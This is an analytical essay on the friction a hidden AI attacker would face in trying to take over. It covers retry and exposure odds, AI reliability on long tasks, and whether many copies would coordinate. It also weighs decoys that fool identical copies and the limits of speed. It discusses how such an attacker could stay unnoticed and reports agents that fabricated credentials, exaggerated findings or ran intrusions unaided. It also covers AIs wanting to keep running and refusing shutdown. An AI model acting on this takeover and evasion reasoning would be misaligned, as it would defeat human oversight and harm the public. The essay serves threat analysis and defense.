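An AI attacker that depends on secrecy can't rehearse its whole attack. It could practice the technical steps by installing the victim's software on its own machine and attacking it repeatedly, but it couldn't rehearse a government's reaction to a blackout without causing one. Elkus imagines an AI that simulates its takeover, finds that hucksters and stubborn homeowners keep thwarting it, and gives up. A real simulation might well make the takeover look too easy, because it would include only the kinds of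 difficult human behavior that the AI had already thought of.

Asking for help is also risky. When an ordinary AI agent gets stuck, it can ask its user what to do. Criminals who use AI help it in the same way, and *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes hackers turning into "AI agent babysitters". An AI attacker acting against everyone's wishes has no user to help it. It could ask human experts under a false pretext, but they would then answer the question as the pretext framed it.

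A hidden attacker has to seem normal while it works on its plan. If its developer still runs it as a product, it must keep doing its ordinary work well enough that nobody investigates, and it can plan only with the time and computing power it can use without leaving a suspicious record.

Failure is probably the most serious of these burdens. A hidden attacker's first visible failure might reveal to the defenders that they are under attack, and they would then start looking for the attacker. An army doesn't have this problem when an assault fails, because its enemy already knows there is a war. An AI that attacked openly, or that had a government protecting it, would also avoid the problem, but it would face defenders who were already trying to stop it.

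### A plan with ten steps

An attacker's chance of success can depend heavily on whether it can retry failed steps. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that an attacker must complete all ten steps of a plan and that each attempt at a step succeeds 90 percent of the time. With no retries, the chance of completing the plan is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35 percent. If the attacker can retry each step once without penalty, each step succeeds 99 percent of the time and the whole plan about 90 percent of the time.

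Now suppose that the attacker may retry as often as it likes, but that every failed attempt carries a risk of exposure that ends the whole plan. If p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and f is the chance that a failure is fatal, the attacker completes a given step with probability

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

and the plan with that probability raised to the tenth power.

| Success per attempt | No retries | One free retry per step | Unlimited retries, 30% of failures fatal | Unlimited retries, 5% of failures fatal |
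|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 90% | 72% | 95% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 17% | 16% | 72% |

An attacker that could keep retrying without consequences would eventually finish the plan at either level of reliability. If 30 percent of failures end the attack, the more reliable attacker still has a 72 percent chance of finishing, but the less reliable one has only a 16 percent chance. So adaptation removes a lot of friction when failure has few consequences, but much less when somebody is likely to notice it.

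The two 72 percent figures are equal because the result depends on how many fatal failures the attacker can expect for each success. In this example, cutting the risk of exposure from 30 to 5 percent helps a clumsy attacker as much as raising its reliability from 60 to 90 percent. Noticing failed attempts can therefore help defenders as much as making the attempts harder.

The example overstates the attacker's difficulty by assuming that exposure always ends the plan. Defenders may ignore an alarm or attribute it to an ordinary criminal. But the example also leaves out a difficulty, since a sighting that doesn't end the plan may still make later steps harder. And it assumes that each failure is just bad luck, so the next attempt is as likely to succeed as the last.

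### Would an AI change plans like a chess engine?

Participants in an online forum discussed whether an AI would be unusually good or unusually bad at adapting. One had heard that people can recognize chess programs by how often they change plans. Human players pick one or two lines of attack and stay with them, while a program seems to change goals from one move to the next. The participant expected an AI takeover to look similar, because human armies need a simple strategy that everyone can follow, such as a landing in northern France, while an AI with far more working memory could pursue a thousand plans at once.

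The participant then passed on someone else's objection that this assumed planning would take an AI little effort. The objector thought that agents built on language models are particularly weak at medium-term planning and at recovering when a plan goes wrong. The first AI systems able to threaten humanity might therefore plan badly, need a lot of effort to plan, and do less of it. Another participant accepted that weak systems would make the first attempts, and thought that one of those might even succeed, but said that a strong AI could run separate plans for each country, and hundreds within a country. The same AI could advise every rival politician by phone, posing as a mysterious friend.

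A chess program can readily switch plans because the whole board is visible, the rules never change, and considering a move doesn't alert its opponent. An AI attacker that switched plans would leave behind leads that investigators might find, such as half-paid contractors and software on machines it no longer needed.

Running many plans at once helps only if exposing one doesn't expose the others. The attacker in the example succeeds in 60 percent of its attempts, and 30 percent of its failures are fatal. With one plan, it has a 16 percent chance of success. Two unconnected plans would raise that to about 30 percent. If the two run side by side and exposing either one ends both, the chance drops to about 4 percent, because the attacker makes twice as many mistakes in a given time and doesn't finish much sooner. A thousand plans might suit an attacker that is very reliable or no longer needs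 to hide, but for one that must stay hidden, each extra plan is another way of getting caught. Its copies would also need to work together, which adds friction.

### How reliable are AI systems on long tasks?

The claim that AI agents recover badly from setbacks has quickly become outdated. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for a task that the model is expected to complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that horizons on largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

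Long tasks do test an AI's ability to recover from setbacks. The typical example of a several-hour task in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem. A thousand one-hour problems in a row don't count as a long task. At the present rate, time horizons would grow about tenfold in a year, to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

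Other researchers have checked the measurements. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every variation of the analysis, but that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The longest horizons are especially uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for one model, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so a tenfold increase doesn't always mean the same amount of progress.

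A 50 percent success rate would be very poor for an attacker that can't risk failing. At that rate, an attack with ten steps and no retries would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. To have an even chance of completing all ten steps, the attacker would need to be about 93 percent reliable on each. A sensible attacker would therefore choose steps well within its abilities, so its time horizon at 95 or 99 percent reliability would be more informative than its horizon at 50 percent. METR publishes horizons at 80 percent but not at 99 percent, because measuring the latter would take many more tasks.

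Retrying would help an AI attacker with only some of the steps it fails. When METR ran GPT-5 on tasks close to its 50 percent time horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, a single attempt at a random task has a 50 percent chance of success. A second attempt raises that to 58 percent, and no number of attempts raises it above 67. If every failure were bad luck, a second attempt would raise it to 75 percent, and enough attempts would raise it to nearly 100. An attacker that kept retrying a step it couldn't do would gain nothing and would risk exposure every time. It would have to recognize that it couldn't do the step and find another way.

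That takes judgment, and current models look weaker there. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research institute Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that led its capabilities index, on work that its staff do. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

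Figures from inside the AI companies are also lower than METR's. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46 percent of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and failed 75 percent of the complex coding tasks that involved running trained models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares company data with horizons estimated for the same models from their general capability scores. At 80 percent success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizons OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also discusses the possibility that some of the real tasks were impossible for anyone, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

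METR's tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic check of the answer, and METR found that agents do worse on messier work. An AI attacker would face both kinds of work. Breaking into a computer is fairly similar to METR's tasks, because the attacker can usually tell whether it got in, but deciding whether an official believes a cover story is much less similar. Present systems would therefore probably meet less friction in the technical steps of a takeover than in those that involve dealing with people. A far more capable AI might not have this weakness, but it would have few chances to test its judgment about seizing power before relying on it.

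### Attacks that AI systems have already run

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in which hackers had its model Claude do much of the work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) includes a diagram of the attack, and CyberScoop counted at least four points in it where a human checked Claude's output or sent it back for more work. Claude also made up credentials, exaggerated its findings and presented public information as important discoveries. Trying a made-up password against a real target produces a failed login, which is one of the easiest things for defenders to log, whereas in a practice exercise it only wastes a few seconds.

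AI systems have needed less supervision since then. *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* (Moyo, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face detected and contained an intrusion that an AI agent had carried out from start to finish. In November, Google described what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack, by Russian-speaking hackers using a tool known as exploit_agent. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) notes that such tools give up stealth for speed and leave obvious traces even when they succeed. In the ten-step example, AI systems have become much more reliable, but each attempt is still easy to see.

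These cases may make AI attackers look clumsier than they are. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 289 attacks from January 2023 to mid-November 2026 in which someone used AI or credibly appears to have used it. The AI ran 25 of them on its own. The database includes only attacks that somebody noticed and wrote about, so quiet ones would be missing.

The people behind these attacks also had less reason to be careful than an AI attacker might. A criminal gang that loses one operation can start another the next day, so it may risk being noticed in order to move faster. An AI attacker that expected exposure to be fatal would have reason to try fewer things and wait longer between them. It would be harder to catch, but it would give up much of the speed and persistence that are supposed to be its advantages over humans.

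## Do many copies of an AI act as one?

An AI attacker that has to move carefully could try to compensate by running many copies of itself. Clausewitz attributed much of an army's friction to the individuals who make it up, any of whom can delay the rest. Copies of an AI model are far more alike than soldiers are, because they all run on the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. An army of copies might therefore avoid much of the friction that human armies face.

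How much friction an AI attacker made up of many copies would escape depends on what the copies share. Copies that share aims want the same outcome, those that share information know what the others have learned, and those that share errors are all fooled by the same things. These are often conflated in arguments about AI takeover, but copies could agree completely about what they want and still know nothing of each other's work.

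### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could defeat humanity without being much smarter than people, if there were enough of them. He imagines a system that can do anything a remote worker can, and assumes it arrives around 2036 and costs far more to train than to run. Using figures from a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra, he estimates that the computing power that trained the system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. That is over 100 times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and work out how to run on less hardware, which might bring their number into the billions.

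Humans could try to switch off the servers. Karnofsky expects the copies to behave well at first and wait for a good opportunity, while companies put them to work throughout the economy. They might use persuasion, money or threats to get people to rent property for them, or make a company's servers appear to be doing the company's work. Once they had a site that nobody could easily shut down, they could build weapons and robots there.

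All of this assumes that the copies cooperate. Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that humans, for some reason, keep building AI systems that work together against them, and he leaves the reasons for other essays. But a great deal depends on this assumption. The employees of a large company outnumber its directors by thousands to one, and they almost never seize control of it. Karnofsky compares an AI uprising to a revolution, in which people who have put up with a government for years start fighting once they see a chance to act together. The comparison is a good one, but unpopular governments can also last a long time, partly because their opponents can't tell who else would join in.

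### Would the copies be on the same side?

Matthew Barnett, a former researcher at Epoch AI, thinks people who talk about "the AI" staging a coup are treating what might be a billion copies of a model as a single agent. Human plotters have to organize a coup, hide it and keep control afterwards. Barnett sees no reason why a huge population of AIs would find this easy.

He also doubts that the population would be united. Rival companies train their own models and then adjust them for different uses, so many of the AIs wouldn't be copies of each other. A forum post, *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, predicts vicious competition between countries over chips and AI technology, because some might see a world dominated by a single AI power as a threat to their existence. Even exact copies might not side with each other. They could have what philosophers call indexical preferences, which refer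 to whoever holds them. For example, if each copy wants "me" to keep running and there is only enough hardware for one, the copies would be rivals even though their values are identical.

People who expect unity reply that a company with a good AI worker has every reason to copy it into millions of jobs, so there could be enormous groups of near-identical copies even with competing developers. This seems right, and Karnofsky's several hundred million AIs were all copies of one system anyway. Competing developers still matter because AIs outside the group might stay out of the fight or side with the humans. Nobody knows whether future models will have indexical preferences.

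Some people expect copies to cooperate without exchanging messages. A copy might realize that every other copy in its position will reason as it does, and so choose the action that works best if they all take it. (Decision theorists call one version of this idea logical decision theory.) Barnett answers that this misidentifies the difficulty of coordination, which is mostly in fitting many agents' efforts together without waste. Copies are also rarely in the same position. One may be reading a defense ministry's email while another writes shoe advertisements. Both might want to rebel at the right moment, but the one writing advertisements doesn't know when that is.

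Somebody can train one copy of an AI further and send the changed weights to millions of others. No human organization can do this; an army that adopts a new drill, for example, has to teach it to every soldier. But the weights don't include what each copy has learned since it started. To share that, the copies have to send each other messages, or somebody has to collect what they learned, train a new version on it, check the result and distribute it. A hidden attacker would have to do either without anyone noticing the traffic.

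Barnett expects AIs to get better at coordinating gradually, so people could see the danger growing and pull back. His critics reply that gradual improvement can still end with AIs that act as one, and that people often fail to stop harms they saw coming. Others say they always expected the threat to come from one agent that improves itself until it can win alone, perhaps with some copies it has designed to work well together, rather than from a billion cooperating copies. This scenario would avoid most of the difficulties Barnett raises, but it assumes an AI far beyond human ability, which Karnofsky's argument was meant not to require.

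AIs that remained rivals might still cooperate against humans. One participant in these discussions cited the European powers, which fought each other constantly yet divided up Africa with relatively little fighting among themselves. Another pointed out that those powers never made peace with each other. Rivalry among stronger parties sometimes protects a weaker one. Siam, for example, kept its independence partly because Britain and France each preferred a buffer state to a shared border.

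### Could different AIs merge?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, has suggested that AIs could go further than an alliance and merge. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compares two ways for companies to cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things that the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to get everyone in the larger company to serve its interests. Dai thought that merging might suit two AIs much better than it suits companies, since they could create a third AI to act for both of them.

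Dai's later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, describes merging as combining the AIs' utility functions, which are mathematical statements of what each one wants. The post is partly a reply to the economist Robin Hanson, who hoped that AIs would respect human property because they would use the same laws to keep the peace among themselves. Dai answers that AIs able to merge would not need laws among themselves, so humans couldn't count on those laws for protection.

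The post also argues that an AI that lets humans shut it down or alter it could hardly merge with one that doesn't. Dai worried that this would put safer AIs at a disadvantage. It would also help human defenders, though, because an AI attacker would face friction when it tried to recruit AIs with this safety feature.

Nobody can read a utility function out of a present model and add it to another model's. One of Barnett's critics pointed out that people already routinely merge models by combining their weights. Barnett replied that this doesn't reliably produce one agent that pursues both sets of values, the result Dai's argument depends on. Two AIs that wanted to merge would also each have to check what the other really wanted, and an AI able to deceive humans might be able to deceive another AI. Dai may be right about systems that can inspect each other thoroughly, but present systems can't.

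### What happens when AI agents work as a team?

Agents with the same weights and the same instructions can still get in each other's way. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Besides the single agent, they tried four kinds of team:

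- agents that worked separately and pooled their answers at the end
- agents that debated as equals
- agents that worked under a coordinator
- agents that worked under a coordinator but could also talk to each other

This came to 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement, because one model was no longer available for two of the task sets. In these, all members of a team ran on the same model. An earlier version of the paper, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), gives the average results. The changes in the table are relative to the single agent's success rate.

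| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Worst kind of team | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | −35% | +9% |
| Common office tasks | 63% | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line computer work | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −39% |

On average, teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents, but results varied widely between tasks. A question about a company's finances splits naturally into parts. One agent can read the news, another can read the company's official filings, and a third can study its operations, while a coordinator combines the findings. Making a stone wall in Minecraft can't be divided so usefully. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and made the wall in three turns. A team assigned one agent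 to research the recipe, another to check supplies that all the agents could already see, and a third to do the only step that mattered.

Teams also helped less when the single agent was already good. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents is unlikely to help once one agent succeeds about 45 percent of the time. This rule correctly predicted the effect of teamwork in 94 percent of their checks on software and command-line tasks, though they call it a practical guide rather than a universal law.

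Mistakes spread most in teams whose members never checked each other. From records of the runs, Kim and colleagues estimated that errors and poor coordination caused 17.2 times as much extra work for agents working separately as for single agents, and 4.4 times as much for agents under a coordinator. Failure rates differed much less. Single agents failed 53 percent of tasks and agents working separately failed 63 percent, while agents under a coordinator failed about as often as single agents.

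Communication between agents also added turns. A single agent needed about 7 turns for a task. Based on the researchers' fitted curve, a team of ten would need about 157, although they tested no team larger than nine.

The experiment gave each team the same total computing budget as the single agent, so each team member had less computing power. This is a fair model of an attacker hiding on a few stolen machines, whose copies must share limited hardware, but a poor model of Karnofsky's scenario, in which every copy has enough hardware to work as well as a person.

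A study by Mert Cemri and colleagues, published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, examined how teams of agents fail. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), they looked at seven popular systems for running such teams on more than 200 tasks and found that the teams often did barely better than one agent. They sorted the failures into 14 types. In one breakdown, about 42 percent of failures came from how people had set up the task or the team, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop. About 37 percent came from agents that failed to pass on information or worked from conflicting assumptions, and the rest came from poor checking or stopping too early. Most of these problems are similar to ones Clausewitz would have known from the Prussian headquarters of 1806.

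The agents in Cemri's study shared a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that each hold private information, as copies scattered across different victims' networks would. These agents can't have some of the failures Cemri found, such as losing a shared conversation history. But they also have failures that don't occur in a shared workspace, for example when nobody discovers that one agent has an ability the team needs.

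Identical instructions don't guarantee cooperation either. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, researchers told eight models to maximize the revenue of their whole group, in a setting where they lost nothing by helping. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17 percent of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 percent. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. Small rewards for sharing largely stopped this, so better training might too.

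Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) also reported that two models working together on code did worse than one alone. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) found that models that do well alone often do worse when they collaborate.

Together these results are good evidence that shared weights and instructions don't remove friction by themselves. They are much weaker evidence about future systems, because many of the models date from 2025, the teams were small, and developers have strong commercial reasons to train their models to work together.

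### A search with 949 sessions

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reported a success by a much larger group of agents. Constantin (2026) describes how they worked in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*. Anthropic's scientists gave Claude one brief, to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents then worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. They scored 3,564 candidate families of partner genes and sent 19 reports to humans. One agent made the discovery when it noticed a repeating pattern in the DNA beside an unusual enzyme.

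The agents did more than search by brute force. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that ordinary search programs miss anything their designers didn't tell them to look for. Human experts can spot unexpected features, but they can't read billions of entries. Copies of a capable model can apply something like expert judgment to far more data than any team of experts could cover.

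How much the agents did on their own is disputed. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the finding matched work his team there had shared with Claude. He also suspects that people guided the search more than Anthropic suggested, according to Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). If they did, the search is weaker evidence that agents can decide where to look, but it still shows that hundreds of sessions can divide up a large job.

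Few large jobs need less coordination than searching a database. Most sessions could go ahead without waiting for the others, and a failed session wasted little more than its own computing power. One good report was enough to make the whole search worthwhile. The agents also had many more tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) to work with. They used 215.6 million, or about 227,000 per session, while Kim and colleagues' teams had about 4,800 for a whole task. The 949 sessions were spread over a day, so they may not all have run at the same time.

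Small teams of specialized agents have also done well. Clinical Laboratory International describes Robin, a system from the research organization FutureHouse in which two agents search the scientific literature and a third analyzes laboratory data and proposes further experiments. Robin's work is closer to the financial tasks, in which each agent does a separate part and the results have to fit together.

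Parts of a takeover would resemble the DNA search. An AI attacker could have thousands of copies looking for flaws in different programs, and a copy that found nothing wouldn't set back the others. Extra copies would help less with seizing and holding a power station, because each step depends on the last. A simultaneous attack on many targets would be harder still, because one copy that started early could alert everyone.

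Copies can also easily split up the search for human helpers, but anyone they contact may report the approach as suspicious, a risk that doesn't exist when they search a DNA database. Extra copies are therefore most useful to a hidden attacker for work it can do on its own machines.

### What fools one copy may fool them all

Copies of a model tend to share its blind spots. A lie or decoy that fools one copy is likely to fool another in the same situation, just as every copy of a program has the same flaws.

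Asking several advisers is an ordinary protection against error, but it works less well when the advisers are copies that make the same mistakes. If three advisers are each wrong 10 percent of the time, independently of each other, the majority is wrong about 3 percent of the time. If they are copies that go wrong on the same questions, the majority is wrong 10 percent of the time.

Discussion doesn't reliably correct agents' errors. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied 3,211 failed runs in which agents had several rounds to correct each other. The runs failed more often because agents left an error uncorrected or settled on the wrong answer than because of isolated mistakes in the first round. Many failures appeared only after the agents had seen each other's replies. In some runs, a minority had the right answer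 and the others suppressed it.

Copies don't make exactly the same mistakes, however, because their output usually has a random element and each copy has seen different things since it started. In *Agents in biology*, Luebbert describes a test in which research agents had to retrieve virus sequences from a public database. Even the strongest models weren't consistently accurate enough until the researchers gave them a tool that always performs the retrieval the same way, which raised accuracy to nearly 100 percent. Real copies therefore fall somewhere between independent individuals and a single mind.

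The difference between these extremes matters a great deal, but it doesn't always favor the same side. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has 100 copies and the defenders set two traps. The first is a false password that raises an alarm if any copy tries it, and each copy has a 2 percent chance of doing so. The second is a trick for shutting copies down, which has a 90 percent chance of working on each copy.

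| | Copies err independently | Copies err identically |
|---|---|---|
| At least one copy tries the false password | 87% | 2% |
| The trick shuts down all 100 copies | 0.003% | 90% |

While the attacker is hiding, identical copies are an advantage, because 100 of them are no more likely than one to make a mistake that exposes it. Once the defenders are trying to remove every copy, that uniformity could be disastrous for the attacker, because a trick that works on one copy would probably remove them all. If the copies varied, some would almost certainly survive.

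Defenders can also set more than one false password. If they set 50 different ones, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of fooling the model, the chance that at least one works is about 64 percent, even against identical copies.

Defenders could improve these odds by practicing. If the attacker is a copy of a model whose weights the developer still has, researchers can run that model on isolated machines and see what deceives it. They can also ask a captured copy the same question in a thousand different ways, restarting it each time so it doesn't remember earlier attempts, which no interrogator can do with a human prisoner. The practice would be less useful if the attacker had changed its own weights since it escaped or had learned to recognize such tests.

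An AI attacker could protect itself by making its copies different. But their goals might then differ too, in which case Barnett's objections would apply again. Different copies might also be harder for the attacker to predict. Kim and colleagues' few web-search trials with mixed teams suggest that variety doesn't automatically improve teamwork. Mixed teams under a coordinator did 12.6 percentage points worse than teams made up only of the strong model. Mixed teams of peers did 2 points better, mostly because of their stronger members.

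Human defenders already have the variety that an attacker would have to create, which is part of why they are slow to agree. The calculation with the false password applies to them as well. If a message has a 2 percent chance of deceiving each official, it will probably deceive at least one of a hundred, and one stolen password may be all the attacker needs. But even a message with a 90 percent chance of deceiving each official will almost never deceive all hundred. People share rumors, training and software, so they aren't fully independent, and the real chance of deceiving all of them is higher than the figure in the table. Even so, it is much harder for an attacker to make every official believe the same story than to find one careless employee.

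## How much does speed change the balance?

Even if an AI attacker's copies coordinate badly, each might think many times faster than a human official. If a government needs two weeks to agree on a response, the problem could change before it acts. But thinking is only part of any operation, and an attacker that plans a delivery in a second still has to wait for the truck to arrive.

### Boyd's loop

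The best-known argument for speed comes from John Boyd, the fighter pilot who wanted commanders to magnify the enemy's friction. He described conflict as a cycle in which each side observes the situation, orients itself by working out what it means, decides what to do, and acts. Soldiers call this the OODA loop, after the initials. Each action changes the situation, so the cycle starts again. According to the *Maneuver Warfare Handbook*, a side that consistently completes the loop faster gains a tremendous advantage, because it is already doing something different by the time the slower side acts. Kratman's critical article, *Indirectly Mistaken Decision Cycles*, quotes a US Marine Corps manual as saying that the advantage grows with each cycle until the slower side is "overcome by events".

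Suppose an AI attacker gets into a bank's network through one employee's account. By the time the bank closes that account, the attacker is using a second, and by the time the bank finds the second, the attacker is using a third. Each of the bank's responses would have worked if it had come earlier.

In the slides published after his death as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), Boyd advises compressing your own time while stretching out the adversary's, so that the adversary can't form an accurate picture of events. Richards (2017), in *The Essence of Strategy*, sums this up as repeatedly changing the situation faster than the other side can figure you out.

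People now cite Boyd's theory in favor of speed, but it began partly as an explanation of why the faster aircraft lost. One of his first examples was air combat in the Korean War, where the US Air Force believed its F-86 fighters had shot down ten Soviet-built MiG-15s for each F-86 lost. According to From Balloons to Drones' *The Korean War and the OODA Loop*, which questions that ratio, the result puzzled Boyd because the MiG was faster, flew higher and turned more tightly. He came to think that what mattered was how quickly a pilot could switch from one maneuver to another.

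INFORMS (2010), a professional society for operations research, calls the popular version of Boyd's OODA loop, in which the shorter loop always wins, an oversimplification. Boyd knew that making bad decisions quickly is no advantage. Luft (2023), in *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat*, adds that many wars would have ended differently if the fastest side always won. An earlier version with the same title, from The Strategy Bridge, gives the example of the Schlieffen Plan, Germany's plan to defeat France quickly in 1914, whose speed couldn't make up for its inflexibility.

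Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* argues that a slower side can still keep the initiative if it understands its opponent better. In its invented example, the slower side can see how the faster side is interpreting events, but the faster side can't do the same. An AI attacker reading the defenders' email might have the advantage in both speed and understanding, but only in speed if the defenders had studied a copy of the same model.

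Boyd's list of lightning campaigns, which Richards reproduces, has twelve successes and five failures. It counts Germany's 1941 invasion of the Soviet Union as a success and its campaign there that winter as a failure. The Germans moved faster but didn't finish the war, so the Soviets had time to recover. Boyd also thought that guerrillas got inside their enemies' decision loops, although one of his successful cases, China, lasted from 1927 to 1949. Guerrillas do this largely by being hard to find and predict, and slow human defenders could do the same.

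### What happened in 1940 and 1991?

Watts bases his comparison of decision cycles on two campaigns. In May 1940, the Germans sent their main attack through the Ardennes, which the Allies thought impassable. On the morning of May 13, French commanders still expected the main attack through central Belgium. Hours later, General Heinz Guderian's tank corps crossed the river Meuse near Sedan. Guderian pressed on with less than two-thirds of his forces and ignored the threat to his flanks. By May 15, in Watts's judgment, the Germans were in effect making two moves for every Allied one.

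In 1991, Iraqi commanders spent 39 days under air attack without realizing that the American-led coalition was moving two corps hundreds of miles to the west. Once the ground offensive began, they could locate coalition units only when those units attacked. Watts thinks the coalition had two moves, possibly more, for every Iraqi one, so its advantage in cycle time was, if anything, slightly larger than Germany's had been.

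The gap in options may have been smaller, at least at first. Iraq could have negotiated its way out of Kuwait without giving up its sovereignty, whereas France, Belgium and the Netherlands had no such choice in 1940. But within days of the main fighting, the losing side in each war had few useful options left.

These cases don't isolate the effect of speed, because both losers also misjudged where the main attack would come. Speed made that mistake harder to correct but didn't cause it. Even a slow French army would already have been in the right place if it had expected an attack through the Ardennes.

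Defenders who have time to respond may not use it. In December 1941, American commanders in the Philippines learned of the attack on Pearl Harbor nine or ten hours before Japanese aircraft struck the islands. They had enough time to get ready but didn't hurry, because they wrongly believed that Japanese fighters based on Formosa lacked the range to reach them, and correctly assumed that Japan's large carriers were busy at Hawaii. Human defenders could easily underestimate an AI's abilities in the same way.

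### Seeing the missile too late

Watts uses figures from air combat because a fight between a few aircraft is easier to analyze than a campaign. Analysts reconstructed 112 engagements over Southeast Asia between December 1971 and January 1973 in which at least one side lost an aircraft. Of the crews shot down, 81 percent either didn't know they were under attack or found out too late to respond effectively.

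More than 20 percent of the crews shot down noticed the attacker just before the missile or bullets hit, but by then they had no good options left. An alarm about an AI attacker would be similarly useless to a power company's staff if it came after the attacker had locked them out of their controls, unless someone could still open a switch by hand.

Small advantages can also have large effects. In the early 1980s, American pilots flew more than 1,200 engagements in simulators, with one side using a new missile that could hit aircraft beyond visual range. The missile helped that side overall, but the outcome of any one fight usually depended on very small differences across many human and technical factors, of which situational awareness mattered most. In an earlier practice fight between two teams of four, one team failed to target two of its opponents at the start, and all eight aircraft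 were "shot down" in 1 minute and 52 seconds.

Better information could produce a much larger advantage. A data link called JTIDS showed each pilot where friends and enemies were and which targets the rest of the flight had chosen. F-15s with JTIDS flew against F-15s supported by radar aircraft, a combination that had done extremely well in the Gulf War, and beat them by at least four to one. The pilots with JTIDS won because they knew more when they made their decisions, not because they thought faster, so a fast AI attacker with poor information shouldn't expect the same result.

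### What can faster thinking not speed up?

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expects powerful AI to absorb information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. By powerful AI, he means systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, not the models of 2024. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he imagines millions of such AIs as a country that can take ten cognitive actions for each one of ours. In both essays, he says that the response time of the physical world may limit these systems.

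An AI attacker could use its speed to read stolen documents, write software, compare plans and draft messages, but it couldn't make concrete set faster or get a ship across an ocean sooner. Amodei notes that cells and animals grow at their own pace, and that hardware, existing software and communicating with people also take time. Scientists often have to run experiments in sequence because each depends on the last, so some projects have a minimum length that no amount of intelligence can reduce. More thinking also can't replace missing data. Physicists, for example, can't choose between many of their theories until a particle accelerator produces more results.

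Amodei also lists human constraints, such as laws and people's reluctance to change their habits. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) gives human, institutional and legal constraints more weight than he does. An AI attacker could ignore the law and forge a permit instead of waiting months for one. But if its plan required a warehouse manager to act on the permit, it would still have to wait for the manager to get to work and read it.

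Forecasts of very fast AI allow for such delays. *AI 2027* is a detailed fictional scenario that its creators present as one of many possible futures. According to the summary in Knowt's *AI 2027*, 200,000 copies of an AI programmer each work at 30 times human speed, yet AI research goes only four times as fast because computing power is scarce. Leaving aside the number of copies, we would expect that gain if about 22 percent of the work couldn't go any faster. Later in the scenario, 300,000 copies of a better model work at 50 times human speed.

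### A 100-day operation

The following example shows how much waiting matters. Its numbers are invented for illustration. Human attackers would need 100 days for an operation, made up of 60 days of thinking and digital work and 40 days of waiting for deliveries, construction and other people. An AI that thinks s times as fast would need

40 + 60/s

days. The defenders have a decision cycle of two weeks, so each full turn takes them 14 days.

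| Speed of thinking | Length of the operation | Full turns for the defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 100 days | 7 |
| 10 times faster | 46 days | 3 |
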